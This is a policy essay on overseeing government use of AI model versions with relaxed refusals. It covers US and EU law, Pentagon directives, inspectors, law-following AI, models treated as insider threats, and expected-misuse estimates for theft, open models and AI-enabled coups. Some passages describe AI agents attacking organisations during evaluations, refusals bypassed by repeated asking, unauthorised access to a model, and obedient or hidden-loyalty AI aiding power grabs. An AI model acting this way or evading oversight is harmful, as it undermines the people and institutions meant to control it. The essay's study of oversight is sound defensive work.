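The number of strikes makes such questions hard to answer without good records. US Central Command uses Maven Smart System, a platform that includes Claude and other AI tools, to suggest points of interest and speed up decisions. Manson and Chang report that the US military hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by 6 April. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who directed the project behind Maven, worries that officers will use the time AI saves to make more decisions instead of better ones.

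An inspector could examine a random 1% of those 13,000 strikes. At half a working day each, the 130 cases would take 65 working days. If officers had approved 5% of the targets without a real review, the sample would almost certainly include at least one such case (1 − 0.95¹³⁰ = 99.9%). If the fault affected only 0.1% of the strikes, the chance would be about 12%. Sampling can reveal a common failure but will probably miss a rare disaster, which needs its own investigation. Sampling and investigation both require the military to have recorded what the model recommended and what the officer did next.

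### State laws and the EU AI Act

California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to a bill analysis for the California Legislature. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

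These duties can cover a helpful-only model but don't single out relaxed versions. A developer could file its summary without stating how many employees can use a model that doesn't refuse. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, and involve one of a few listed dangers, such as help with a biological weapon. An executive's use of a helpful-only model to collect compromising material on politicians would fall outside that definition.

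*California SB 53* (2025) excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so a developer doesn't have to assess what the Pentagon might lawfully do with a relaxed version. A foreign spy's theft of that version would presumably still count, since it isn't a federal activity.

The public will see little of what developers report. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts the incident reports and internal-use assessments from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on incidents, but the figures must be anonymised and combined. To protect trade secrets or national security, developers may also redact the documents they publish, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

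New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in March that closely follows California's law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York. That wording seems broad enough to include a model that only the developer's staff use. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours, so a company that discovered one on a Monday morning would have to tell New York by Thursday, but might have more than another week to tell California.

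New York's final AI safety law omits whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California has such protections. They matter particularly for internal deployment, because a colleague may be the only witness when an employee misuses a model.

Hochul's memo on the law also allows for developers losing track of some versions. According to a passage reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a developer reporting an incident with a model that an unaffiliated third party has modified may describe the limits of what it knows. If a customer trained away the refusals on its own computers, the report might contain little more than a statement of those limits.

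Illinois' SB 315 addresses outside audits, which New York dropped from its law. An auditor can check whether a company's account of its internal access is true, but only if the audit covers versions with fewer refusals. An auditor who only tested the public model and read the company's safety policy would not find the helpful-only version.

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs them. A model version with fewer refusals that only an army uses is therefore outside the Act. If the police start using the same system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act covers that use. An agency with both military and civilian duties should keep separate logs for each, because otherwise nobody can show which rules applied to a request.

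### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, sets rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Senior officials must oversee the development, testing and use of autonomous weapons, with some exceptions. The department has revealed little about which weapons have gone through this process, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

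The directive regulates what a weapon does, not how often a language model refuses. A model that searches Americans' location data falls outside it, and a model that ranks targets for an officer may too, because the model itself isn't a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Under that proposal, the directive's reviews could cover a model's recommendations as well as the missile.

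In his June memorandum, NSPM-11, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The Pentagon had apparently not published a new version by early December. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, had asked the Pentagon to explain by 26 June how the update would prevent friendly fire. He also warned that an adversary might manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing an incident that made the US lose access to foreign bases or airspace.

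Congress may write some of the rules into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its annual defence bill, whose provisions on autonomous weapons and military AI largely follow a bill by Coons and Reed (2026), the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. Liang reports that covered systems would have to let operators intervene and keep records of target selection data and logic. The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures and near misses.

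Those records would let investigators compare an officer's decision with the information the officer had, which would help them more than a general demand for human judgement. But the Pentagon's testing office, which would check the systems, faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The House version of the defence bill is less specific, and the Senate's protections against domestic surveillance are weaker than those in rival Democratic bills. In November, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain.

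### Inspectors, Congress and the courts

An inspector general investigates an agency from within and has a legal right to see its records. Inspectors with clearance can read classified prompts that the supplier can't, if the agency has kept them. The defence secretary can stop an investigation to protect operational plans or intelligence, but the inspector must then inform Congress. The president can also dismiss inspectors, as Trump did with the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025.

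Inspectors also need rules to judge conduct against, but an agency may be able to suspend its own rules. The Department of Homeland Security prohibits using AI for improper large-scale surveillance. But under a directive that took effect in September 2026, its chief AI officer can waive any requirement, including the prohibitions. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that a waiver doesn't require independent review, notice to Congress or an end date, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*.

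MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* says that the chief AI officer must consult relevant officials, document the reasons for a waiver and stay within the law. An inspector can therefore ask for the file, but must first suspect that a waiver exists. Automatically sending every waiver to the inspector general would solve this without making the waivers public.

The Pentagon has stricter record-keeping rules for software development. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, since 8 September approved AI coding services must let designated authorities audit and monitor their use, and software teams must record which models and versions they used. If intelligence and planning units kept the same records, an investigator could tell whether a bad answer came from the standard model or from one that refuses less.

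Congressional committees can demand classified briefings and issue subpoenas, while a single senator's letter has no legal force. The majority party controls the subpoenas, so the November election could have a large effect. Democrats will run both chambers from 3 January 2027, and Reed, who co-wrote the autonomous weapons bill, is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Democrats have promised intense oversight of Pentagon contracts. A committee could start by asking for the refusal rate of each model version on a classified network and a list of all waivers.

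Courts can force officials to produce documents, but somebody has to sue first. Anthropic could sue because the Pentagon had publicly penalised it, and the case made public the emails between Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael that Constantin describes in *Anthropic* (2026). People under secret surveillance rarely know enough to bring a case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that a group of lawyers and journalists could not sue because they couldn't show that the government would intercept their communications.

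People can file freedom-of-information requests without proving an injury. The Intercept used them to get the Pentagon's AI contracts, and the advocacy group Democracy Forward obtained documents on a Homeland Security surveillance system. But the answers often arrive late and incomplete. The Homeland Security documents show that work on that system had begun by 2020, six years before FedScoop reported it. An agency can also release only what it wrote down, which is another reason to require logs from the start.

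### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. These evaluators could check who uses a company's helpful-only models and whether anyone reads the logs. Anthropic's work with METR suggests that outside review can help even before the reviewers find anything, since staff discovered the January breach while assembling transcripts for METR.

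On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A board committee could help address misuse by executives, whom an ordinary security team may be afraid to challenge. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

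Both pledges could improve oversight of developers' staff, but they offer little for classified networks, because an evaluator at Anthropic can't see prompts that are hidden from the company. The government also has a conflict of interest, because it oversees the accord while buying from companies that signed it.

A voluntary scheme from June has a similar problem. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that developers can submit advanced models to the federal government for review before release, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. The NSA also reportedly uses restricted AI models for its own cybersecurity work. An agency that may want a version of a model with fewer refusals shouldn't be the only one to judge how dangerous that model is.

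### Confidential reports, published rules and two approvers

Confidential reports to a regulator, such as California's internal-use summaries, let a company describe its weaknesses without helping attackers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that transparency alone is insufficient. A regulator that only receives summaries can't tell an honest one from a misleading one. The reports are worth keeping, but the regulator should also be able to demand the underlying logs, interview staff and test a sample of the model versions itself. For classified work, the regulator would have to be a federal body with cleared staff, since a state office has no right to see the material.

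A government version could also come with published rules on what it will and won't do. Anthropic's public constitution doesn't fully cover its specialised models, so outsiders have no text to judge them against. Officials may object that a detailed list would show adversaries what an agency is working on, so the developer could publish broad rules, such as a ban on identifying peaceful protesters, and keep the test questions secret. An inspector with security clearance would then run the tests and publish whether the model passed. Agencies can require disclosures under the order against ideological bias, but these can't replace published rules because they go to the buyer, not the public. The White House guidance behind the disclosures also doesn't bind national security systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*.

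Dual authorisation requires two people to approve an action. Developers can use it for staff access, and an agency could require it before anyone turns off a safeguard. Suppose each approver accepts one improper request in ten. If they judge independently, both will accept one in 100. If the second always follows the first, the rate remains one in ten, so adding a second officer under the same commander may provide little protection.

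The military would object mainly to the delay. An agency can shorten the delay by requiring two approvals for a category of use, valid for a fixed period, instead of two for every prompt. The second approver could be a lawyer who reports to a different official. In an emergency, one officer might approve access for a few hours, with an automatic notice to the inspector general.

### Models that refuse illegal orders

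*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that AI agents should have a general duty to obey the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates the argument, which starts from the law on human agents. An employee who breaks the law on an employer's orders remains responsible, which stops employers from using staff to escape their own duties. An AI agent should likewise refuse to break the law, even when doing so would benefit its principal.

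This would restore a check on relaxed versions that doesn't depend on anyone outside finding out. A government model could help with lawful violence but refuse to fabricate evidence against a journalist, whoever gave the order. Helpful-only models in a laboratory would need an exemption, since researchers have to measure what a model can do without refusals.

The law is often harder to apply than in this example. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many laws depend on human concepts such as intent, and that conduct that is harmless when one person does it may be harmful when a system does it at superhuman speed or scale. A model also has only some of the facts. An officer may have a warrant that the prompt doesn't mention, or may claim to have one that doesn't exist.

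A model required to refuse only clearly illegal orders avoids many of these mistakes. Armies already expect soldiers to refuse manifestly unlawful orders but don't let them veto doubtful ones. When an order's legality depends on a missing fact, such as whether there is a warrant, the model could prompt the user for the warrant number and record the answer so an investigator can check it. Testers could measure false refusals by giving the model lawful orders that look suspicious.

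Even a model that follows the law perfectly would carry out abuses that the law permits. If an agency could lawfully buy location records and search them for protesters, the model would help. Limits on such work would have to come from a contract or a new statute. The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" also creates a risk for a developer that adds these refusals on its own initiative. Congress could remove that risk by requiring the refusals in government models.

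*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) considers it reckless to wait for a solution and naive to assume that the legal order will adapt by itself. Even with the legal questions unanswered, a narrow duty covering the clearest crimes would at least produce evidence about how often models built with it refuse wrongly.

### The model as an insider

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that agencies should treat an AI model itself, and not only its users, as a possible insider threat. An insider is somebody whose authorised access could harm national security, deliberately or by accident. AI models are now used on classified networks, and GenAI.mil has more than 1.3 million users. Yet most of the government's insider-threat rules refer to a "person" or "personnel", so they may not cover a model that leaks a file or sabotages a task.

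Pistillo and colleagues propose that agencies test each model in situations designed to provoke misconduct in its particular job, monitor it continuously and block harmful actions, and keep further controls in place for misconduct that gets past the testing and monitoring. Agencies would also decide in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model from access, as they do for people with clearances.

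The comparison with people has limits. Fear of prison may deter an employee but not a model, and thousands of sessions may share the same flaw, while a disloyal officer is only one person. Pistillo and colleagues concede that a model that misbehaves in artificial tests won't necessarily do so in use. But their measures rely on testing and containment, which don't require a model to have human motives. And in the breaches of July 2026, agents attacked real organisations, although this happened during evaluations and not in an agency's daily work.

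A more serious problem is that the agency would do the monitoring, and could use it to find and remove models that refuse improper orders. Pistillo and colleagues list whistleblowing as a possible leak, which makes sense for a model that secretly emails a newspaper. But refusing an order leaks nothing, so agencies shouldn't count it as disloyalty. The inspector general should receive a copy of the monitoring records, including every case in which an agency replaced a model after the model refused an order.

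### Signs that oversight has failed

- Nobody can produce a current list of the people and AI agents that can use the relaxed version.
- A user, or that user's superior, can alter the logs.
- The staff who receive alerts need permission from the team under investigation before they can stop the work.
- Usage grows for a year without a single reported problem. Security staff can find out whether anyone is looking by planting a harmless but suspicious request and seeing whether an alert follows.
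- Officials keep renewing waivers meant for an emergency.
- The second approver has never rejected a request, or approves most of them within seconds.
- After a disaster, neither the supplier nor the agency can establish which model the staff used and what it told them.

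## Estimating whether reserving unrestricted AI for states reduces misuse

Even a complete record of what an agency did with a relaxed version wouldn't settle whether the agency should have had it. Some people want to reserve unrestricted models, which have no safeguards, for states, because states are few and answer to voters and courts. Others fear that this would give the most help to the users who could do the most damage. A simple calculation shows what each side has to assume.

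### A worked example

For each group of users, the expected misuse in a year is:

number of users × yearly chance of an attempt × chance of success × harm per success

The total is the sum over all groups. In this invented example, one unit of harm is the damage from one successful attack by a member of the public:

| | Public | States |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million people | 20 agencies |
| Yearly chance that each attempts misuse | 1 in a million | 1% |
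| Chance of success with safeguards | 1% | 10% |
| Chance of success without safeguards | 5% | 30% |
| Harm per success | 1 | 100 |

The public makes 100 attempts a year, while the agencies together make one every five years (0.2 a year). Public misuse causes 1 unit of harm a year with safeguards (100 × 1% × 1) and 5 without them. State misuse causes 2 units with safeguards (0.2 × 10% × 100) and 6 without them.

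| Policy | Public misuse | State misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for everyone | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Unrestricted models for states only | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| No safeguards for anyone | 5 | 6 | 11 |

Reserving unrestricted models for states is better than giving them to everyone but worse than giving them to nobody. Other numbers would change the gaps between these policies but not their order, provided that safeguards make attempts less likely to succeed and that one group's access doesn't affect another group's misuse. With ten times as many public attempts, for example, the totals would be 12 with safeguards for everyone, 16 with unrestricted models for states only, and 56 with unrestricted models for everyone.

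Supporters of reserving unrestricted AI for states have to show that state access reduces misuse by others, that it comes with oversight, or that applying safeguards to everyone isn't realistic.

### How often people and agencies would try

A developer can't directly observe how often people attempt misuse. It can count the requests that its filters flag, but the filters may flag a curious student and miss a criminal who splits a plan into harmless-looking requests or uses another company's model.

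There are too few cases to estimate a rate for states. If 20 agencies went ten years without an attempt, the true yearly chance of one could still plausibly be as high as 1.5% for each agency, which is more than the example assumes. Agencies can also classify the evidence, so nobody could be sure that there had been no attempts.

Counting agencies also misses how many people inside them have access. GenAI.mil alone has more than a million users. A clerk who looks up a former partner and a president who wants a list of opponents would both count as state misuse, but a better estimate would treat them as separate groups, because misuse like the clerk's is far more common and misuse like the president's is far more harmful.

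Oversight could reduce the number of attempts. For the states-only policy to match universal safeguards, oversight would have to cut state attempts to a third, from 1% to 0.33% per agency (1 + 6 ÷ 3 = 3). This assumes that the oversight exists only because the agencies have unrestricted models. If the same inspectors would also watch agencies that use ordinary models, the total for universal safeguards would fall to about 1.7, and reserving unrestricted models for states would again lead to more misuse.

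### How much safeguards stop

Safeguards made a large difference in OpenAI's tests, where the standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of attack requests and the specialist version completed 95%. The example uses a much smaller gap, between 1% and 5%, because completing a request is only one step in an attack. The attacker also needs a target, some skill and a way to avoid arrest, and may be able to get similar help elsewhere.

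The example probably overstates how well safeguards restrain states. It assumes that they cut a state's chance of success by two-thirds, but the models in *PowerBench* refused only 23.6% of requests that amounted to a power grab. If refusals stopped that share of state plots, the chance of success with safeguards would be about 23% instead of 10%. The total with safeguards for everyone would then be 5.6 units, and the total with reservation would be only 1.4 units higher.

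This oddly helps the case for reserving unrestricted AI for states, because they would gain little from losing safeguards that barely restrain them. It is equally a reason to train models to recognise power grabs better, and each improvement would increase the protection lost by exempting states.

### Open models

As open-weight models improve, the public gets unrestricted help even where developers keep safeguards on their own services. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated how far open models were behind closed ones between January and May 2026. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

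The lag rises to six months if an open model counts as having caught up only when its estimated score is strictly higher than the closed model's. Epoch AI also says the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and leading companies don't always release their best models.

For misuse, how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in dangerous fields matters more than how far they lag in general. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier on short hacking tasks. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model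 for hacking when it was released, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

It is unclear whether the lag has kept shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October estimate that GLM-5.3, then the best open model for hacking, was six to seven months behind. AISI and Epoch use different tests, so their figures can't be combined to show a trend.

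Models that lag behind the most capable ones can still be dangerous. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. The safeguards on such models do little to prevent misuse. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

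Suppose open models let members of the public succeed 3% of the time, whatever developers do with their own services. Open models might also raise the chance of success from 10% to 20% for states that have only a safeguarded model from their supplier.

| | Safeguards for everyone | States only | No safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No open models | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Open models help the public | 5 | 9 | 11 |
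| Open models help the public and states | 7 | 9 | 11 |

The last column stays the same because everyone already has something better than an open model. It would rise too if open models reached people no developer serves.

In the bottom row, the total under reservation is only 2 units lower than under open access and only 2 units higher than under universal safeguards. The policy therefore matters less for capabilities that open models already have, and mostly affects the last few months of progress. Those months can still bring large gains. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a memo by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites a British government assessment that AI's cyber capabilities double every four months. At that rate, a model six months behind has about 35% of the leading model's capability.

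### Theft and leaks

Reserving an unrestricted model for states fails if the recipients can't keep others from using it. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt warn that foreign or criminal groups could steal a model's weights, train a copy on its answers, or get unauthorised access to it. They add that security depends on the developer, its contractors and every partner organisation. The Discord group that gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on its first day reportedly included a contractor's employee.

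If each of the 20 agencies had a 2% chance of losing control of its version in a given year, the chance of at least one loss would be 33%. Assuming a loss would put the unrestricted model in the public's hands for a year, the total under reservation would rise from 7 to about 8.3. It could be higher still, because a hostile intelligence service would probably keep a stolen model for itself and use it more skilfully than most people could.

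In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues expected well-resourced attackers to get restricted code through espionage, but thought a combination of measures could reduce the risk from less capable attackers. If they are right, reserving unrestricted AI for states protects better against amateurs than against the foreign intelligence services that agencies most want to stay ahead of.

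Theft is a risk even without reservation, because a thief who copies the public model's weights can train away its refusals. But reserving an unrestricted version for states may put copies in more places, and a thief could use those copies without retraining them. Keeping the agencies' version on the developer's own servers avoids most of this extra risk.

### Defence against other attackers

The example so far treats the groups separately, but an agency might use an unrestricted model to find weaknesses and repair them before anyone else exploits them. Preventing public misuse still can't justify the states-only policy by itself, because even if agencies prevented all public misuse, state misuse would cause 6 units of harm, twice the total under universal safeguards.

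The defensive case therefore depends on a third group, such as foreign states and criminal gangs that use their own, stolen or open models regardless of the rules. If this group does 40 units of harm a year, agencies must prevent 10% of that harm to offset their own extra misuse. If it does 8 units, they must prevent half. The estimate should count only the harm that agencies prevent because their model refuses less, since a model with safeguards can already find and fix many flaws.

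How likely are such reductions? *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways in which AI may affect cyber conflict and concludes that no single answer covers them all. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) says that continuous AI-driven defence might shift the balance towards defenders in the longer term, though this would take sustained investment and coordination.

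CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that AI tools are powerful when defenders combine them with trusted access, quick decisions about priorities and an effective way to fix flaws. If defenders lack these, attackers could find and use flaws faster than defenders can patch them. Giving an unrestricted model to an agency that can't fix the flaws it finds would therefore add to the risk of state misuse without reducing the risk of misuse by anyone else.

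Open models also help some defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the July breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, calls this overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Papadatos's point also applies to states, whose agencies have slow, old systems too.

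### The case for reservation

Reserving unrestricted models for states is attractive partly because there are few users to watch. If inspectors spent 1,000 hours a year on each of the 20 agencies, they would need 20,000 hours. The same hours spread over 100 million members of the public would allow about 0.7 seconds per person. But inspectors can't learn much in 1,000 hours unless the agency shows them its records.

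The second argument for reserving unrestricted models for states is that officials can be held accountable, while an anonymous user answers to nobody until the police find them. This argument is strongest for ordinary abuses, such as an officer who looks up a neighbour. It is weaker when leaders order the misuse or hide it, and it fails if they use the model to disable the institutions that would hold them to account.

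States also have defensive duties that private users lack. Under proposals for "differential access", a developer or government decides who gets a dangerous capability so that defenders have it before attackers do. *Asymmetry by Design* describes three levels. Developers would promote low-risk capabilities widely, manage access to medium-risk ones, and deny the most dangerous ones by default. Even at the strictest level, some defenders would get access so that they could prepare before adversaries had similar tools.

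OpenAI and Anthropic make much the same case for their programmes for vetted defenders, but Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the government to have a larger role because developers can't see classified intelligence about threats and only the government can repair software written for its own use. They also warn that access alone doesn't help much. Claude Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models, and a hospital that operates all day can't stop to install every patch.

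This argument supports giving defenders a head start, not giving states exclusive use. The memo includes contractors and operators of critical infrastructure among the recipients. Suppose that 1,000 vetted firms each had a 0.1% yearly chance of attempting misuse, that unrestricted access raised their chance of success from 2% to 10%, and that each success did 5 units of harm. Their access would add 0.4 units of misuse a year, a tenth of what the 20 agencies add. If the firms prevented as many attacks as the agencies, giving them access would be a much better choice than giving it to the agencies. The 5 units are a guess, set low because a software firm has no police or soldiers to act on the model's output.

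The National Academies conclude that controlled access may slow the spread of offensive capabilities but is unlikely to last. Once open models can do a particular task, refusing to help the public with it does little to reduce misuse and still blocks legitimate requests. Whoever manages the restrictions should therefore review them each time a better open model appears.

### The warning about central access

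The opposing argument is older than today's chatbots. Brundage and colleagues considered "central access licensing", in which people use an AI system through a provider's computers without seeing its code. They noted that the provider could limit how fast people used the system, which would make some large-scale attacks uneconomic, and could forbid malicious uses in its terms. Most AI companies now work this way.

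But they warned that concentrating AI services in a few organisations might make those organisations more likely to misuse them, whether through a rogue insider or with the leaders' approval. Some participants in the workshop that led to the work thought concentrated power was the greatest threat from AI. The group largely set this danger aside because it had chosen to study direct attacks, so it did not estimate the risk. One of the 26 authors, Dario Amodei, now runs one of the companies that decide who gets models with fewer refusals.

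One question they left open is how a user can tell whether the provider is malicious. The states-only policy makes this harder to answer, because the public would not have the unrestricted model or any way to learn what it does for the agencies that use it.

### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) develops this worry in detail. People who seize power illegally have always needed many others to help them, or at least not to stand in their way. Soldiers can refuse to fire, clerks can deliberately lose paperwork, and analysts can call a journalist. If AI does more of these people's work, a leader needs fewer of them, and the reluctant ones lose their power to obstruct.

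"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three main risk factors: AI systems loyal to an institution's leaders, hidden loyalties built into a model, and exclusive access for a few people to capabilities useful in a coup. Reserving unrestricted models for states deliberately creates the third, and comes close to creating the first if the model is helpful-only.

Suppose that a plot needs ten officials and that any one of them can stop it by refusing or exposing it. Now suppose that an obedient model does the work of eight:

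| Chance that each official cooperates | Plot needs ten officials | Plot needs two officials and the model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 25% |
| 90% | 35% | 81% |
| 99% | 90% | 98% |

Each figure is the probability that nobody stops the plot. Obedient AI raises it most where officials are most likely to resist, and only a little where they already obey. A country with a conscientious civil service therefore has more to lose than a dictatorship from replacing its officials with AI, even though that country may look like the safest recipient.

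The calculation assumes that officials decide independently whether to cooperate. But plotters choose people they trust, which makes cooperation more likely, and one public refusal may encourage others. The exact figures are therefore unreliable, but a plot that needs fewer people still has fewer chances to fail.

The argument also affects two numbers that the original example held fixed. If leaders expect less resistance, they may try more often. Doubling state attempts would raise the states-only total from 7 to 13.

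Exclusive access may also make a state's attempts more likely to succeed. With open access, journalists, courts and opposition parties could use an unrestricted model to expose a plot. If this reduced a state's chance of success from 30% to 10%, the total under open access would be 7 (5 + 2), the same as under reservation. Davidson and colleagues favour sharing access to dangerous models among several independent institutions, rather than with everyone, and making rules against using AI for coups.

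The advantage of exclusive access could grow even if the lag stayed the same. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, forecasts how much AI will speed up software research. In June 2028, the best internal model would multiply the pace of research by 2.8, and a model three months older by 2. In February 2029, with the same three-month lag, the factors would be 84 and 9. These numbers are speculative, and they are about research rather than seizing power. The post mostly argues for giving outside safety researchers better access, and expresses only slight concern ("a little worried") about the government having much better access than the public.

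### How well the replies hold up

One reply to the coup argument is that most current AI systems can't arrest anyone. A model may draw up a list of journalists, but officers still have to arrest them and can refuse, so some human check remains. That check is weaker if the officers see only their own part of the plan, or if the model has written a convincing false reason for each arrest. Weapons that act without people would weaken it further.

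Another reply is that plotters don't need a special version, because they could use an open model a few months later. That reduces what safeguards on an official model can achieve. But the plotters would have to get computers and recruit engineers to set up the model and someone to connect it to government data, and any of these people could expose them. An official version already has access to that data for an accepted purpose.

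Human officials start abuses as well as prevent them. An AI system that takes no bribes and records each request could reduce misuse by lower-ranking staff, such as the sale of police records. This benefit comes from the logging and from having fewer corruptible staff, not from the model's obedience, which mainly helps the person in charge. An agency could get the same benefit from a model that still refuses illegal orders.

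Supporters also point out that hostile states, which fall in the third group of attackers above, will build unrestricted models whatever democracies do. This is a good reason to help defenders, such as an army facing a foreign missile force. It doesn't show that the army also needs a model that will help its commander arrest a judge.

The best reply is that states may not need a fully unrestricted model. They could use a law-following model, which would do lawful military and intelligence work but refuse clearly illegal orders. If it kept a state's chance of succeeding at misuse at 10%, the total would stay at 3, and agencies would still get most of what they need.

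A version that relaxes some refusals and keeps others is hard to build, because relaxing some can weaken the rest and a model often can't tell a lawful arrest from an unlawful one. The approach works best when someone outside the agency hosts the model or regularly checks that it still refuses what it should.

### Where expected value misleads

Multiplying probabilities by harms works well for frequent, separate events such as car accidents, but state misuse is rare and its instances are linked. If the 20 agencies act independently, each with a 1% yearly chance of attempting misuse, the chance that two or more attempt it in the same year is about 1.7%. If they all obey one leader who has a 1% yearly chance of ordering it, the chance that all 20 attempt it in the same year is 1%.

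The expected number of attempts is 0.2 a year in both cases, so the formula gives the same answer. But 20 simultaneous abuses would do more than 20 times the harm of one, because the police, the tax office and the intelligence service could no longer stop one another. The public's attempts are less likely to coincide, although they can if thousands of people learn about the same flaw or jailbreak on the same day.

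The formula also treats each year separately. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one successful misuse by an agency is 33% with safeguards and 70% without them. If voters and courts can correct each misuse, the yearly totals are a fair guide. If instead one success in ten is permanent and does 100 units of harm in each of the next 30 years, the average harm per success rises from 100 units to 390. Reservation then causes about 16 more units of harm than universal safeguards, instead of 4.

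Members of the public could also do irreversible harm, for example with an engineered pathogen. If one in 1,000 successful public attacks did 10,000 units of harm, total harm would be about 13 units with safeguards for everyone, 17 with unrestricted models for states only, and 61 with no safeguards. This greatly strengthens the case against open access but doesn't support unrestricted models for states, which still add 4 units of harm compared with safeguards for everyone.

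The yearly chance that an agency attempts misuse is the most important probability in the estimate, and the one people know least about. If an analyst thinks it is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%, the extra harm from reservation would be 0.4, 4 or 40 units, which averages 14.8. Using only the middle figure would understate the expected harm by almost three-quarters. Even the average depends almost entirely on whether 10% is a serious possibility.

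Better calculations won't settle that question, so the approver should also consider how easily a decision can be reversed. A government can grant more access later if the risk proves small, but it may be unable to withdraw access from leaders who have used it to remove their opponents. Waiting is also risky, because an enemy could attack first. Together, these risks favour a limited version for defence, with an expiry date, over a complete ban or a permanent exemption.
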